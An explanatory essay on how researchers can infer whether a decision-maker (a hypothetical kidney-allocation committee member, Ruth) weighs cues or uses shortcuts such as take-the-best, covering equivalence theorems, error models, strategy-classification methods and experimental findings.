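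Once the formulas are fixed, each answer limits what the weights can be. In the case with the 45 per cent target, a researcher who knew that Ruth cared about shares could read her two answers in favour of the north as a sign that her target slightly favoured the north. Without that knowledge, the same answers look like a wish to give the north everything. A model built with that knowledge would also consist of considerations Ruth had named herself, which should make it easier for her to correct.

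Flanigan and Si have not tested this procedure on people. Translating words into formulas is also difficult. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule gets credit for each case in which it saves the larger group, or that it fails if it ever saves the smaller one. Flanigan and Si suggest keeping several readings open and asking further questions when the difference would affect a decision.

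A more basic weakness is that people may state the wrong priorities. They may leave out something that influences them, or name a principle that sounds good but has little influence on their choices. How often this happens is an empirical question. Flanigan and Si think it reasonable to assume that the most important priorities come to mind most readily. Gigerenzer thinks people often can't state the rule behind their intuitions, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. If Ruth forgot to mention criminal records, the program would have to attribute their influence to her other priorities or to noise.

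Her choices would reveal some of these mistakes. If she named waiting time as a priority but it made no difference to her answers, its estimated weight would be close to zero. Her choices can't reveal a mistake about a perfectly inseparable priority, because her answers would be the same whatever its weight. If Ruth says that she wants equal shares for the two districts, a researcher who has only her pairwise choices can't check whether she does. The researcher would need to ask a different kind of question. For example, they could show her two records of a hundred allocations, one evenly split and one not, and ask which hospital she would rather run.

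## Which rules choices can tell apart in principle

Besides a wish for equal shares, pairwise choices can also hide how a person combines cues. Suppose Ruth cares only about the four yes-or-no cues, makes no errors and answers all 120 pairs that those cues allow. Her answers would rule out many strategies but might not show whether she stopped at the first cue on which the patients differed or added up all four.

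### When a weighted sum matches take-the-best

Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, two of Gigerenzer's colleagues, proved that take-the-best performs exactly like a weighted sum whose weights are noncompensatory and fall in the same order. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, describe the theorem as easily proved. The converse holds too, which gives an exact condition. With yes-or-no cues, a weighted sum makes every choice that take-the-best makes if and only if each weight exceeds the sum of all the later ones:

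wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₖ.

For the last cue, this just means that the weight is above zero.

To see why the condition is enough, suppose two patients first differ on cue i. The earlier cues cancel out, and cue i adds wᵢ in favour of the patient whom take-the-best picks. Even if every later cue favours the other patient, together they subtract less than wᵢ, so the weighted sum picks the same patient as take-the-best. If the patients don't differ on any cue, both rules guess.

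To see why the condition is necessary, suppose it fails at cue i, so wᵢ is no greater than the sum of the later weights. Suppose also that two patients match on all the earlier cues, and that the first has a yes on cue i and a no on every later cue, while the second has the reverse. Take-the-best picks the first patient, but the weighted sum either picks the second or gives a tie.

The table applies the condition to Ruth's two sets of weights.

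| Cue | Steep weights | Sum of later weights | Gentler weights | Sum of later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 8 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Long wait | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Large gain in life years | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No criminal record | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The steep weights pass at every cue. The gentler weights fail at dependents, where the sum favours D over C by 6 to 4. They also fail at waiting time. If neither patient has dependents, and one has only a long wait while the other has a large gain and a clean record, take-the-best picks the first, but the sum is tied at 3 to 3.

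Weights of 100, 10, 5 and 1 also pass, and they give the same 120 answers as 8, 4, 2 and 1. So even from perfect answers, we can learn little about how much more Ruth cares about dependents than about waiting. We can learn only that each of her weights, if she has any, is larger than the sum of the smaller ones.

If no pair ends in a tie, four weights that decrease in Ruth's order can produce only fourteen sets of answers to the 120 pairs, and take-the-best produces one of them. If Ruth gives any of the other thirteen, she isn't using take-the-best. If she gives the set that take-the-best produces, she could be using either take-the-best or a weighted sum, and her choices can't show which.

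Weights this steep are uncommon in other fields. Gigerenzer and colleagues found them in 4 of the 20 data sets on which they had compared heuristics with regression. In 32 of Şimşek's 51 data sets, fewer than 1 per cent of the fitted models had them. So a researcher who finds that Ruth's answers require steep weights has learned something fairly specific about her, either about her values or about her way of deciding.

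Only 10 of the 120 pairs can separate take-the-best from a weighted sum with the same order of cues, because dominance or cumulative dominance settles the other 110. A researcher who asked 60 pairs at random would include about five of those 10. Dropping a cue leaves three yes-or-no cues and 28 pairs, and Hogarth and Karelaia show that only one of these pairs separates take-the-best from compensatory weights. In that pair, one patient has only the first cue and the other has only the second and third.

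The theorem also gives someone who weighs cues a reason to stop early. Suppose Ruth uses the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 and works down the list. Once she finds that C has dependents and D doesn't, C leads by 8 and the remaining cues can take away at most 7, so she can stop without risking a different answer. If an experimenter hid the cues in boxes, Ruth would open the same boxes as someone using take-the-best. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, she would have to look further. To choose between A and B, she would need two cues, which put A ahead by 7 with only 3 left.

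Hogarth and Karelaia similarly point out that a person could carry out any of the simple strategies they compare by going through the differences between two options one at a time. The strategies would then differ mainly in when the person stops. On this view, weighing and taking a shortcut are not always sharply distinct, and when the weights are steep, the only difference may be why Ruth stopped.

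### What errors add

Real answers contain mistakes, and these might help tell the two rules apart. In a Bradley-Terry model with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, Ruth chooses C over D about 73 per cent of the time, because C's advantage is only 1. If one patient has a yes on all four cues and the other has none, the advantage is 15 and she almost never chooses the second patient. Suppose instead that she uses take-the-best and gives the wrong answer in a fixed share of cases, whatever the pair. Take-the-best decides both choices on dependents alone, and she makes mistakes equally often on both.

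Averaged over all 120 pairs, the Bradley-Terry version of Ruth goes against her own weights about 5.5 per cent of the time, and about three-fifths of these mistakes fall on the 15 pairs in which one patient is ahead by a single point. A take-the-best user with a constant error rate of 5.5 per cent would make about as many mistakes overall, but they would be spread evenly across the pairs.

Ruth could waver over C and D, but not when all the cues agree, even if she uses take-the-best. This pattern would show that she weighs the cues only if people who use take-the-best made mistakes at a constant rate. Suppose instead that she uses take-the-best but overlooks each cue with a probability of 27 per cent, and guesses if she finds no difference. When she overlooks dependents in the case of C and D, she moves on to waiting time and usually picks D. When all four cues agree, overlooking one doesn't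 change her choice, because the next one points to the same patient.

The table shows how often each version of Ruth would pick the patient whom take-the-best favours.

| Pair | Bradley-Terry, weights 8, 4, 2, 1 | Take-the-best, constant errors | Take-the-best, overlooked cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents against the other three cues (C and D) | 73.1% | 94.5% | 73.3% |
| All four cues agree | over 99.9% | 94.5% | 99.7% |
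| Only dependents differ | over 99.9% | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| Only the criminal record differs | 73.1% | 94.5% | 86.5% |

The last two rows, unlike the first two, can separate the Bradley-Terry model from the version that overlooks cues. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lone difference in criminal records is exactly as hard to decide on as the choice between C and D, because the advantage is one point in both cases. For someone who overlooks cues at random, a lone difference in criminal records is as easy to act on as a lone difference in dependents. These rows separate the two models only because both kinds of error are fully specified. Someone who overlooked minor cues more often than major ones would show a pattern of choices somewhere between the two.

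If Ruth adds up the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 correctly but presses the wrong button 5.5 per cent of the time, her answers have exactly the same probabilities as those of a take-the-best user with that error rate. No pair of options can therefore tell the two apart, however many answers we collect. Evidence against the Bradley-Terry model needn't count against the weighted sum, because they are separate assumptions.

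A mistaken error model can also distort the weights. Suppose Ruth uses take-the-best with constant errors, and a researcher fits a Bradley-Terry model to the first two rows of the table alone. To give 94.5 per cent in both rows, the advantage must be 2.84 whether the other three cues oppose dependents or support them. This is possible only if dependents have a weight of 2.84 and the other cues have a weight of zero. The model would then give each patient a 50 per cent chance of being chosen whenever both have the same answer on dependents, although Ruth has a clear rule for choosing between them. Any study that classifies real participants by strategy has to make some assumption of this kind about errors.

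### Thresholds and circular choices

The equivalence depends on yes-or-no cues. If a cue has more levels, the weights must fall more steeply from one cue to the next, because the smallest difference on a higher cue must outweigh the largest possible difference on all the lower ones. Suppose Ruth first compares waiting time in whole years, then life years gained, which can differ by up to 20. A weight of 21 for each year of waiting and 1 for each year of life reproduces her choices. But if she also counts months of waiting, one extra month adds only 1.75 points, and two extra years of life outweigh it. The first cue needs a larger weight the more finely it is measured, and no weight is large enough if waiting times can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

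Few people would let a one-day difference in waiting time decide who gets a kidney. The psychologist Amos Tversky introduced a rule, the lexicographic semiorder, that avoids this by ignoring differences below a threshold. But these thresholds can lead to choices that no weighted sum can reproduce, as an example with three new patients shows.

| Patient | Years on the waiting list | Years of life gained |
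|---|---|---|
| E | 7 | 5 |
| F | 5 | 10 |
| G | 3 | 15 |

Ruth now compares waiting times first and goes by life years only if the waiting times differ by two years or less. Life years therefore decide between E and F, where she picks F, and between F and G, where she picks G. But E has waited four years longer than G, so she picks E over G, and her three choices form a cycle.

No weighted sum can match this, because F would have to score more than E, G more than F, and E more than G. Transforming the cues nonlinearly, adding context features or replacing the sum with a neural network doesn't help, as long as each patient has one score. Such a cycle can't arise with yes-or-no cues, because a difference on such a cue has only one size, so a threshold either keeps the cue or removes it.

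One circle is weak evidence, because Ruth would produce one a quarter of the time if she tossed a coin for each of the three pairs. Repeated choices tell us much more. Suppose she picks F over E 90 per cent of the time and G over F 90 per cent of the time. Each preference has odds of 9 to 1, and a Bradley-Terry model multiplies them, so the odds of her picking G over E must be 81 to 1. She would then choose E over G about 1 per cent of the time. If she instead follows the threshold rule and errs in one choice out of ten, she chooses E over G 90 per cent of the time.

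Even a reliable circle doesn't show that Ruth stopped early, because she might compare the patients directly and give disproportionate weight to large differences in waiting time. Suppose a two-year difference in waiting time counts for 1 point, a four-year difference for 10, and each five years of life for 2. Then F beats E by 2 to 1, G beats F by 2 to 1, and E beats G by 10 to 4, which is the same circle, even though she weighed both waiting time and years of life in every comparison.

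Tallying can also produce circular choices when cues have several levels. Suppose patient A ranks first on waiting time, second on life years and third on dependents. On the same cues, patient B ranks third, first and second, and patient C ranks second, third and first. If Ruth gives a point for each cue on which a patient is ahead, she chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, each by 2 to 1. Such a circle is strong evidence against any rule that gives each patient a fixed score, but it is only weak evidence for any particular alternative.

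Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, extend Tversky's rule to choices among more than two options. The person discards every option that some other option beats by more than the threshold on the first criterion, then applies the second criterion to the remaining options, and so on until one is left. When Ruth chooses among E, F and G, she first discards G, who has waited four years less than E. She then compares E and F on life years and picks F.

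This provides a test that doesn't need a circle. If E leaves the list, Ruth picks G over F. Removing a patient she wasn't going to choose has changed her choice from F to G. Nobody who gives each patient a fixed score and picks the highest could do that.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that their rule allows exactly the choices that meet a condition they call reducibility. In any collection of choice sets, there must be two options, x and y, such that removing y from a set that includes x never changes what the person chooses. Choices based on ordinary scores must meet a much stricter condition, that removing any unchosen option leaves the choice unchanged. Ruth's choices are reducible because removing G never changes her choice while E is on the list, even though removing E does.

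The simplest pattern that breaks the condition involves three patients. Suppose Ruth prefers E to both F and G in pairs, but picks F from all three. To pick F with a lexicographic semiorder, she would have to discard E because of a patient still on the list. But she prefers E to that patient in a pair, so an earlier criterion must separate the two in E's favour, and she would have discarded the other patient then. She would therefore never discard E. If Ruth repeatedly chose F from the three, neither a lexicographic semiorder nor a weighted sum could explain her choices.

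Most of these results need choices from at least three options. If the researcher can invent the criteria, no set of pairwise choices can refute a lexicographic semiorder. One criterion could favour E over G and treat every other pair as tied, the next could do the same for F over E, and so on for every pair Ruth has chosen from. Tversky suspected that his rule was too restrictive for many purposes, but Manzini and Mariotti conclude that it covers a surprising variety of behaviour. Pairwise choices can test the rule if the criteria are fixed beforehand. If the criteria are the recorded cues, someone who applies the rule without error can't choose a patient who is worse on every cue by more than the threshold.

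This matters for methods that learn the criteria as well as their order. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) describes a method that infers a ranked list of reward functions from pairwise preferences, allowing for errors and indifference to small differences. The method could find a rule like Ruth's threshold without anyone specifying the criteria in advance. But a good fit would be evidence for lexicographic choice only to the extent that the method restricts the reward functions it can use.

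### Shortcuts at the ends of a scale

So far the question has been which of several separate rules Ruth used. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, show that tallying, take-the-best and regression can be points on a continuous scale. A Bayesian regression starts with a prior, which is how plausible different weights are before seeing any data, and then adjusts it to fit the data. The stronger the prior, the less the data affect the weights.

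Parpart and colleagues' first model treats the direction of every cue as known and uses a prior that favours weights close to zero. Strengthening this prior shrinks all the weights towards zero and makes them more alike. Only the sign of the total matters when comparing two options, so tiny equal weights lead to the same choices as weights of 1. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the model therefore makes the same choices as tallying. With an extremely weak prior, it is close to ordinary regression, except that no weight can have the wrong sign.

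Their second model can reproduce take-the-best. It makes a separate prediction for each cue, and each prediction can draw on all the cues. The prior penalizes only a prediction's use of cues other than its own. If the penalty is zero, every prediction is the same as in ordinary regression. If it is infinite, each prediction depends on its own cue alone, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. The model then follows whichever prediction is strongest.

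For example, three cues with validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the first favours one option and the others favour its rival, the strongest prediction is 0.8 and the first option wins, as it would under take-the-best. Adding the three predictions would give 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.2 and the opposite choice. So the model acts on one cue because of the instruction to follow the strongest prediction, which Parpart and colleagues add separately, and not because of the strong prior. If the model instead counts how many predictions favour each option, the same infinite penalty leads to tallying.

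Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets in which simple heuristics had competed with regression. For every data set, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best. They conclude that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it, and that heuristics do well because strong priors roughly match how the world is arranged. In the data set on house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after learning from 20 pairs of houses but lost to it after learning from 100. They deliberately leave out the time and effort of thinking, so their argument doesn't show that a busy person should use an intermediate model. The argument also relies on known outcomes, such as what a house sold for, and Ruth's choices have no such outcomes.

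The result makes "which one did Ruth use?" partly a question of degree. Suppose her weights are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. Whenever a tally has a winner, she makes the same choice as someone who tallies. If one patient's only advantage is having dependents and the other's is a long wait, the tally is tied and the tallier tosses a coin, while a Bradley-Terry model with Ruth's weights gives the patient with dependents a 52.5 per cent chance of being chosen. A researcher would need roughly 1,500 answers to such pairs to distinguish that preference from chance. With fewer, the researcher can only say that Ruth is somewhere near the tallying end.

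A researcher's prior can create the same impression. With twenty answers and a strong prior in favour of equal weights, a fitted model of Ruth will look like tallying whatever she chooses, because the prior affects the fit more than her answers do.

The other part of the question is which steps she follows, and we can't determine that from her position on the scale. She could make the same choices by adding up nearly equal weights or by counting and breaking ties with a hunch. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the mind uses heuristics as approximations that take little computation or uses something closer to their intermediate models. If it uses the latter, they note, heuristics may fit people's behaviour well only because they mimic a more sophisticated strategy. A better fit to choices can't rule this out, because the mimicry would itself produce a good fit.

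### How many answers it takes

Suppose a researcher knows that Ruth uses take-the-best without slips, and only has to find her order of cues. Four cues have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If the researcher also doesn't know whether each cue counts for or against a patient, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of directions for each order, which makes 24 × 16 = 384 rules. An answer to a pairwise comparison can at best halve the number of rules that remain. Eight answers can distinguish at most 256 rules, so the researcher needs at least nine.

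| What the researcher has to find out | Possible rules | Fewest answers |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the cues | 24 | 5 |
| The order, and which cues Ruth ignores | 65 | 7 |
| The order and direction of all four cues | 384 | 9 |

The middle row counts every ordered list of some or all of the cues, using a formula from *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* (Yaman, Walsh and colleagues, 2008). Seven answers may be too few for this row, because Ruth has to guess when two patients differ only on cues she ignores.

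Nine well-chosen questions are enough to tell the 384 rules apart. Four pairs of patients, each differing on a single cue, show which way each cue counts. After that, a pair in which one patient has only a long wait and the other has only a large gain shows which of those two cues ranks higher. Five such comparisons are always enough to rank four cues. For larger numbers of cues, Yaman and colleagues cite a 2007 proof by Dombi, Imreh and Vincze that the number of well-chosen questions needs to grow only in proportion to n log n, a little faster than the number of cues, n.

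But these nine questions can't show whether Ruth uses take-the-best. A weighted sum with the same order of cues gives the same nine answers, however much its weights differ in size. To test whether the weights are noncompensatory, the researcher would have to add two questions from the proof of the theorem. One pairs a patient who has only dependents with a patient who has the other three cues, and the other pairs a patient who has only a long wait with one who has a large gain and a clean record. If Ruth chooses the patient with dependents in the first and the patient with the long wait in the second, any weighted sum that fits her answers must have noncompensatory weights. Her eleven answers, if free of error, would then predict the other 109, but they still wouldn't show whether she adds up weights or uses take-the-best.

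*On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) calculates the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of lexicographic rules, a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is. The dimension is the largest number of questions for which the family contains a rule to match every possible combination of answers. For lexicographic rules with n cues, it is exactly n, even when the cues' directions are unknown. When the questions come at random, the number of examples needed to learn a nearly best rule grows in proportion to this dimension.

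With four cues, for instance, four pairs can each differ on a different cue. Choosing the direction of each cue can then produce any of the 16 possible sets of answers. Schmitt and Martignon show that no five pairs allow every possible set of answers by rewriting the lexicographic rule as a weighted sum whose weights are powers of two, like Ruth's 8, 4, 2 and 1. Weighted sums with n weights and a fixed cut-off also have a dimension of n. By this measure take-the-best is no less flexible than a weighted sum, although it allows fewer complete sets of answers. Its advantage with small samples must come from something other than a lower dimension, such as a better match to the data.

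### Finding an order when some answers don't fit

Even with enough answers, a simple calculation may not find the order. A natural method ranks the cues by validity, as the original take-the-best does, but counts how often each cue agrees with Ruth's choices instead of with correct answers. An example adapted from Schmitt and Martignon shows how this can fail even when Ruth makes no slips. She considers dependents, then waiting time, then life years, and makes four choices.

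| Ruth chooses a patient with | Over a patient with | Dependents | Long wait | Large gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long wait | large gain | no difference | agrees | disagrees |
| dependents | long wait | agrees | disagrees | no difference |
| dependents, large gain | long wait | agrees | disagrees | agrees |
| dependents, long wait, large gain | dependents | no difference | agrees | agrees |

The number of dependents matches her choice in every case where the options differ on it. Life years match in two cases out of three and waiting time in two out of four, so this method ranks life years above waiting time and predicts her first choice incorrectly. Waiting time looks unimportant because it fails to match her choice in two cases where dependents had already settled it.

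A greedy algorithm avoids the mistake. It picks the cue that contradicts the fewest choices, removes every pair that this cue decides, and repeats with the remaining pairs. Here it picks dependents and removes the two middle rows. In the other two rows, waiting time contradicts none of Ruth's choices and life years contradict one, so waiting time comes next. Schmitt and Martignon prove that this algorithm always finds an order without mistakes if one exists.

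Once Ruth makes slips, there may be no order that fits all her choices, and the aim becomes to find the order with the fewest mistakes. Schmitt and Martignon prove that this problem is NP-hard, like the problem of finding which features a person counts. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a result within a fixed multiple of the fewest mistakes. The greedy algorithm can make up to n times as many mistakes as necessary. With four cues a computer can try every rule, but fifteen cues have about 1.3 trillion orders, and a hospital file could easily contain fifteen facts about a patient.

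A researcher who only wants to predict Ruth's choices doesn't need to settle on one order. Yaman and colleagues predict by taking a vote among all the orders that fit a person's answers, or among a sample of them if there are too many. In one of their examples, three answers about options with five cues reduce 326 possible orders to 31. For a new pair, 20 of the 31 favour one option, 7 favour the other and 4 result in a tie, so the prediction is fairly clear even though the correct order is still unknown.

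They also tested the method on simulated people who used fifteen cues. After two answers, the greedy algorithm's worst guesses at the order predicted only about 30 per cent of new choices, which is worse than tossing a coin. Voting did better on average and in the worst cases. The simulated people in these tests made no mistakes.

Yaman and colleagues suggest narrowing the set of possible rules further by sorting the cues into groups, such as the most important ones and the rest, before looking at any choices. If Ruth put dependents and waiting time in the first group and life years and criminal record in the second, the 65 possible rules would fall to 13. In their simulations, this sorting helped most when there were few answers to learn from. However, if Ruth misjudged which cues matter most to her, the program would discard her actual rule at the start, and further choices could not recover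 it.

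## How well strategies are recovered from noisy choices

Yaman and colleagues' simulated people never made mistakes, but a real committee member would. If Ruth sometimes picks a patient whom her own rule ranks lower, no single answer can rule out a strategy, so a researcher has to work out how probable her whole set of answers would be under each strategy. In 2003, the psychologists Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer published what became the usual method for doing this. The evidence on how well it works comes from simulations and from people guessing facts or comparing products, and none of it comes from moral choices.

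### One error rate for each strategy

Bröder and Schiffer start with a few types of question on which the competing strategies disagree. Their questions were about facts, but the table shows the same pattern of predictions with Ruth's cues. The weighted sum has weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Type | First patient has | Second patient has | Weighted sum | Tallying | Take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
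| 1 | dependents, long wait | large gain | first (7 to 2) | first (2 to 1) | first |
| 2 | dependents | long wait, large gain | second (5 to 4) | second (2 to 1) | first |
| 3 | dependents | no criminal record | first (4 to 1) | guess (1 to 1) | first |

Suppose a researcher asks Ruth 100 questions of each type. The patients change from question to question, but within each type they always differ in the same way. The method has four steps.

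1. For each strategy, estimate a single error rate, which is the share of her answers that go against it. Leave out any type on which the strategy can only guess, and set the error rate there to 50 per cent.
2. Calculate how probable her answers would be if she used that strategy with that error rate. If k of her n answers to one type agree with the strategy and e is the error rate, the probability is (n choose k)(1 − e)ᵏeⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiply the results for the three types to get the likelihood, L.
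3. Penalize flexibility. The usual score is −2 ln L + p ln N, where p is how many quantities the strategy estimates from the data and N is the number of answers. Lower scores are better. Pure guessing estimates nothing, and each of the other strategies estimates one error rate.
4. Discard any strategy whose error rate is above a limit, usually 30 or 40 per cent, or whose errors are too uneven across the types to be chance. Choose the lowest score among the rest.

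The method assumes that a person using a strategy errs at the same rate on every type of choice, so it can reject a strategy if the errors are too uneven. Suppose Ruth picks the first patient 80 times on type 1, 70 times on type 2 and 60 times on type 3. Take-the-best matches 210 of her 300 answers and the weighted sum matches 170, so counting matches alone would classify her as a take-the-best user. But someone who used take-the-best and erred 30 per cent of the time should pick the first patient about 70 times on every type. A result as uneven as Ruth's would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so the method rejects take-the-best. It also rejects the weighted sum and tallying, which have error rates of 43 and 45 per cent. The method therefore leaves Ruth unclassified, which is better than giving her the wrong label.

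The method also needs the weights in advance. In factual tasks, the experimenter usually tells participants how reliable each cue is, and those figures serve as the weights. Nobody can tell Ruth how reliable dependents are as a sign of who should get a kidney. If the researcher estimates her weights instead, they can become steep enough for the weighted sum to produce the same choices as take-the-best, and then "first, first, first" is no longer evidence against the weighted sum. Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, points out that the problem exists even in factual tasks, because participants may not weight the cues as the experimenter assumes. He concludes that the published shares of take-the-best users are upper limits.

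How well strategies can be recovered depends heavily on which choices the researcher presents. With four yes-or-no cues, the 120 pairs of patients reduce to 40 patterns of differences, because a cue on which the patients match doesn't affect any of these strategies. Only six of the 40 can separate take-the-best from a weighted sum with the same order of cues. Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, describe how the selection of problems affected tests of the priority heuristic, a lexicographic rule for choosing between gambles. The heuristic did well in the study that introduced it in 2006, but on 89 per cent of that study's problems it predicted the same choice as an established model that weighs outcomes by their probabilities. When later researchers used more problems on which the two predicted different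 choices, the heuristic's performance dropped sharply.

Jekel and colleagues propose treating each strategy's prediction for a question as a point in space, with the choice, the decision time and the person's confidence as coordinates. The researcher then picks the questions on which the strategies' points are farthest apart on average. In simulations with five strategies, these questions identified the right strategy most often, followed by randomly chosen questions.

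A questionnaire of such conflicts won't show how often Ruth uses a rule on ordinary cases, and it may change the rule she uses. The researcher also has to know her order of cues before writing the questionnaire, because type 2 is diagnostic only if dependents are her first cue.

### Errors that depend on how close the options are

When its assumptions hold, the method works very well. In simulations with a constant error rate of 10 per cent and 30 answers per type, it correctly classified about 99 per cent of simulated weighted-sum users. Glöckner simulated an error rate of 25 per cent with 60 answers in all. The method still correctly classified 93 per cent of take-the-best users, 88 per cent of weighted-sum users and 79 per cent of talliers, but only 61 per cent of guessers. It classified most of the other guessers as talliers, because tallying predicted a guess on four of his six types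 of question.

In 2014 the psychologists Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen changed one assumption. Their simulated people used a weighted sum but made more errors when the options were close. In Ruth's points, the probability of picking the first patient was

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × lead)),

which is a Bradley-Terry model. The first patient leads by 5 points on type 1, −1 on type 2 and 3 on type 3, so Ruth would pick that patient 88, 40 and 77 per cent of the time. Her error rates would be 12, 40 and 23 per cent.

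The method identified fewer than 30 per cent of these people as weighted-sum users, left 67 per cent unclassified, and misclassified the rest as talliers or take-the-best users. This is a problem for research on moral choices, which usually assumes that errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. A method that assumes a constant error rate would fail to classify most of the people whom that model describes perfectly.

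Hilbig and Moshagen's repair replaces the single error rate with an order of error rates. Someone who weighs the cues should err least on type 1, where the lead is largest, and most on type 2, where it is smallest:

e₁ ≤ e₃ ≤ e₂ ≤ 0.5.

This allows for many different curves, including the one above. Take-the-best and tallying keep their constant error rates.

The penalty for flexibility then has to change too. The repaired weighted sum estimates three error rates, as many as a model that allows any error rates, but its restrictions admit only one in 48 of the possible combinations. Hilbig and Moshagen therefore used minimum description length, which penalizes a model according to how many of the possible sets of answers it could fit well. They also added a baseline model with no restrictions on the errors. If the baseline scores best, the person is probably using a strategy that isn't on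 the list.

With these changes, the method classified 97 per cent of simulated people correctly, including 99 per cent of those who had caused the trouble. Hilbig and Moshagen also simulated people using a strategy that wasn't on the list, equivalent to Ruth tallying every cue except dependents. Without the baseline, the method misclassified 93 per cent of them as ordinary talliers and the rest as guessers, but adding the baseline left 99.9 per cent unclassified.

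The repaired method needs a lot of answers. Hilbig and Moshagen put the minimum for this set of strategies at 27 per type, or 81 in all. With 30 answers per type, the method could tell a weighted sum with constant errors from one with errors that depend on closeness in 85 per cent of cases, and with 100 it could do so in 96 per cent. The kidney participants whose choices Cousins and colleagues modelled each answered more than 300 questions, but most of these were random pairs, and each of the six repeated pairs came up at most ten times.

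### Slips or switches

Ruth might switch between strategies. Suppose she uses take-the-best on 40 per cent of the questions, tallies on the other 60 per cent, and applies both without error. She then picks the first patient 100 per cent of the time on type 1, 40 per cent on type 2 and 70 per cent on type 3. Measured against the weighted sum's predictions, her error rates are 0, 40 and 30 per cent, an order the repaired method allows. The method would probably classify her as someone who weighs the cues, although neither of her strategies involves weighing them.

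Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or "error"?*, test directly whether people switch strategies. They fit each person's choices with single strategies that allow errors in up to 3 per cent of choices, the same strategies with errors in up to 20 per cent, and mixtures of strategies. In a mixture, the person makes no errors but may use a different strategy for each choice, with fixed probabilities. Davis-Stober and Brown also penalize each model for the range of choice patterns it could fit, because the usual penalty treats the 3 per cent and 20 per cent versions as equally flexible. The two penalties led to the same model in 76 per cent of 25 simulated data sets.

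They then reanalysed Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment on circular choices, in which eight people chose repeatedly between gambles. Two were best described by a single circular strategy with errors of up to 20 per cent. The other six fitted a mixture of strategies that never produce circles. So people may seem to have circular preferences when they are switching between consistent rankings.

However, switching can explain only weak circles. In the circle where Ruth prefers F to E, G to F and E to G, any consistent ranking contradicts at least one of these preferences. If she only switches between such rankings, the percentages of the time she shows each preference can't add up to more than 200. Switching could therefore explain the circle if she shows each preference 65 per cent of the time, which totals 195, but not if she shows each one 90 per cent of the time, which totals 270.

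### Which strategies people seem to use

Hilbig and Moshagen tried both versions of the method on 79 people, who used four experts' ratings to judge which of two fictitious products was better. The original version left more than a third of participants unclassified. The repaired version left only three unclassified and identified 87 per cent of participants as weighted-sum users.

Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen found much the same in a larger experiment, reported in *Formalizing and Comparing Psychologically Plausible Models of Multiattribute Decisions*. They had 104 participants answer 40 questions of each of four types, then classified everyone twice, using two different criteria for choosing between models. Both times, 78 per cent came out as weighted-sum users and 9 per cent as take-the-best users. But the results for error patterns depended on the criterion, with weighted-sum users with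 constant errors making up 46 per cent of participants under one and 32 per cent under the other. Very few people fitted a version of take-the-best in which errors become more common as the person has to check more cues.

These tasks made it easy to weigh the cues, because there were only four, and Hilbig and Moshagen displayed them all in a grid and told participants how accurate each expert was. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, reviewed experiments in which participants could see all the information and found that the share using noncompensatory strategies ranged from 0 to 81 per cent. The low figures tended to come from studies with few cues. In one of the studies with a high figure, airport customs officers decided which passengers to screen, and take-the-best fitted the choices of almost two-thirds of them better than a compensatory strategy did. This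 is about as close as this research gets to a moral choice, since a search burdens the passenger, but the officers' job was to detect offenders.

Pachur then varied the number of cues himself. Participants picked the more valuable of two diamonds, described by either four or eight features. In his first experiment, with 80 people, 12.5 per cent used take-the-best with four features and 45 per cent with eight. In the second, with 160 people, the figures were 1.25 and 10 per cent. More people used take-the-best with eight features both times, but the size of the effect did not replicate. Pachur suggests several possible reasons, including more training and rest breaks in the second experiment. The questions had also changed, as take-the-best and the weighted sum disagreed on all 120 eight-feature questions in the first experiment but on only 18 in the second.

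Many people still weighed the features when there were eight, but they made more errors. Among those classified as using a compensatory strategy, the median error rate rose from 8 per cent with four features to 19 per cent with eight in the first experiment, and from 8 to 29 per cent in the second. This supports the suspicion that the kidney experiments encourage weighing by giving only four or five features per patient. People who kept weighing might also make many more mistakes with a full medical file.

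Compensatory strategies with a constant error rate fit the choices of Pachur's participants better than versions in which errors depended on how close the options were. A researcher studying Ruth would have to try both assumptions about errors.

### Lexicographic models of shoppers

Market researchers have a problem more like Ruth's. There is no correct phone to prefer, and nobody tells shoppers what order to consider features in, so the researcher has to estimate that order from the shoppers' preferences.

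Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, made this practical for fairly long lists. Sixteen yes-or-no features have about 21 trillion possible orders, but the number of preferences a feature predicts wrongly depends only on which features come before it, not on their order. A program can therefore build up the best order from the 65,536 possible sets of features, which took less than two seconds per person on a laptop. The problem is NP-hard, and the work still roughly doubles with each extra feature, but the fifteen facts in a hospital file would be manageable.

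Yee and colleagues asked 339 students either to rank 32 smartphones or to pick the ones they would consider and rank only those. They then predicted how each student would rank two new sets of four phones. They also reanalysed an earlier study in which 201 people rated computers. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| | Lexicographic model | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones: which of two ranks higher | 74.5 | 74.3 |
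| Smartphones: first choice | 59.7 | 54.9 |
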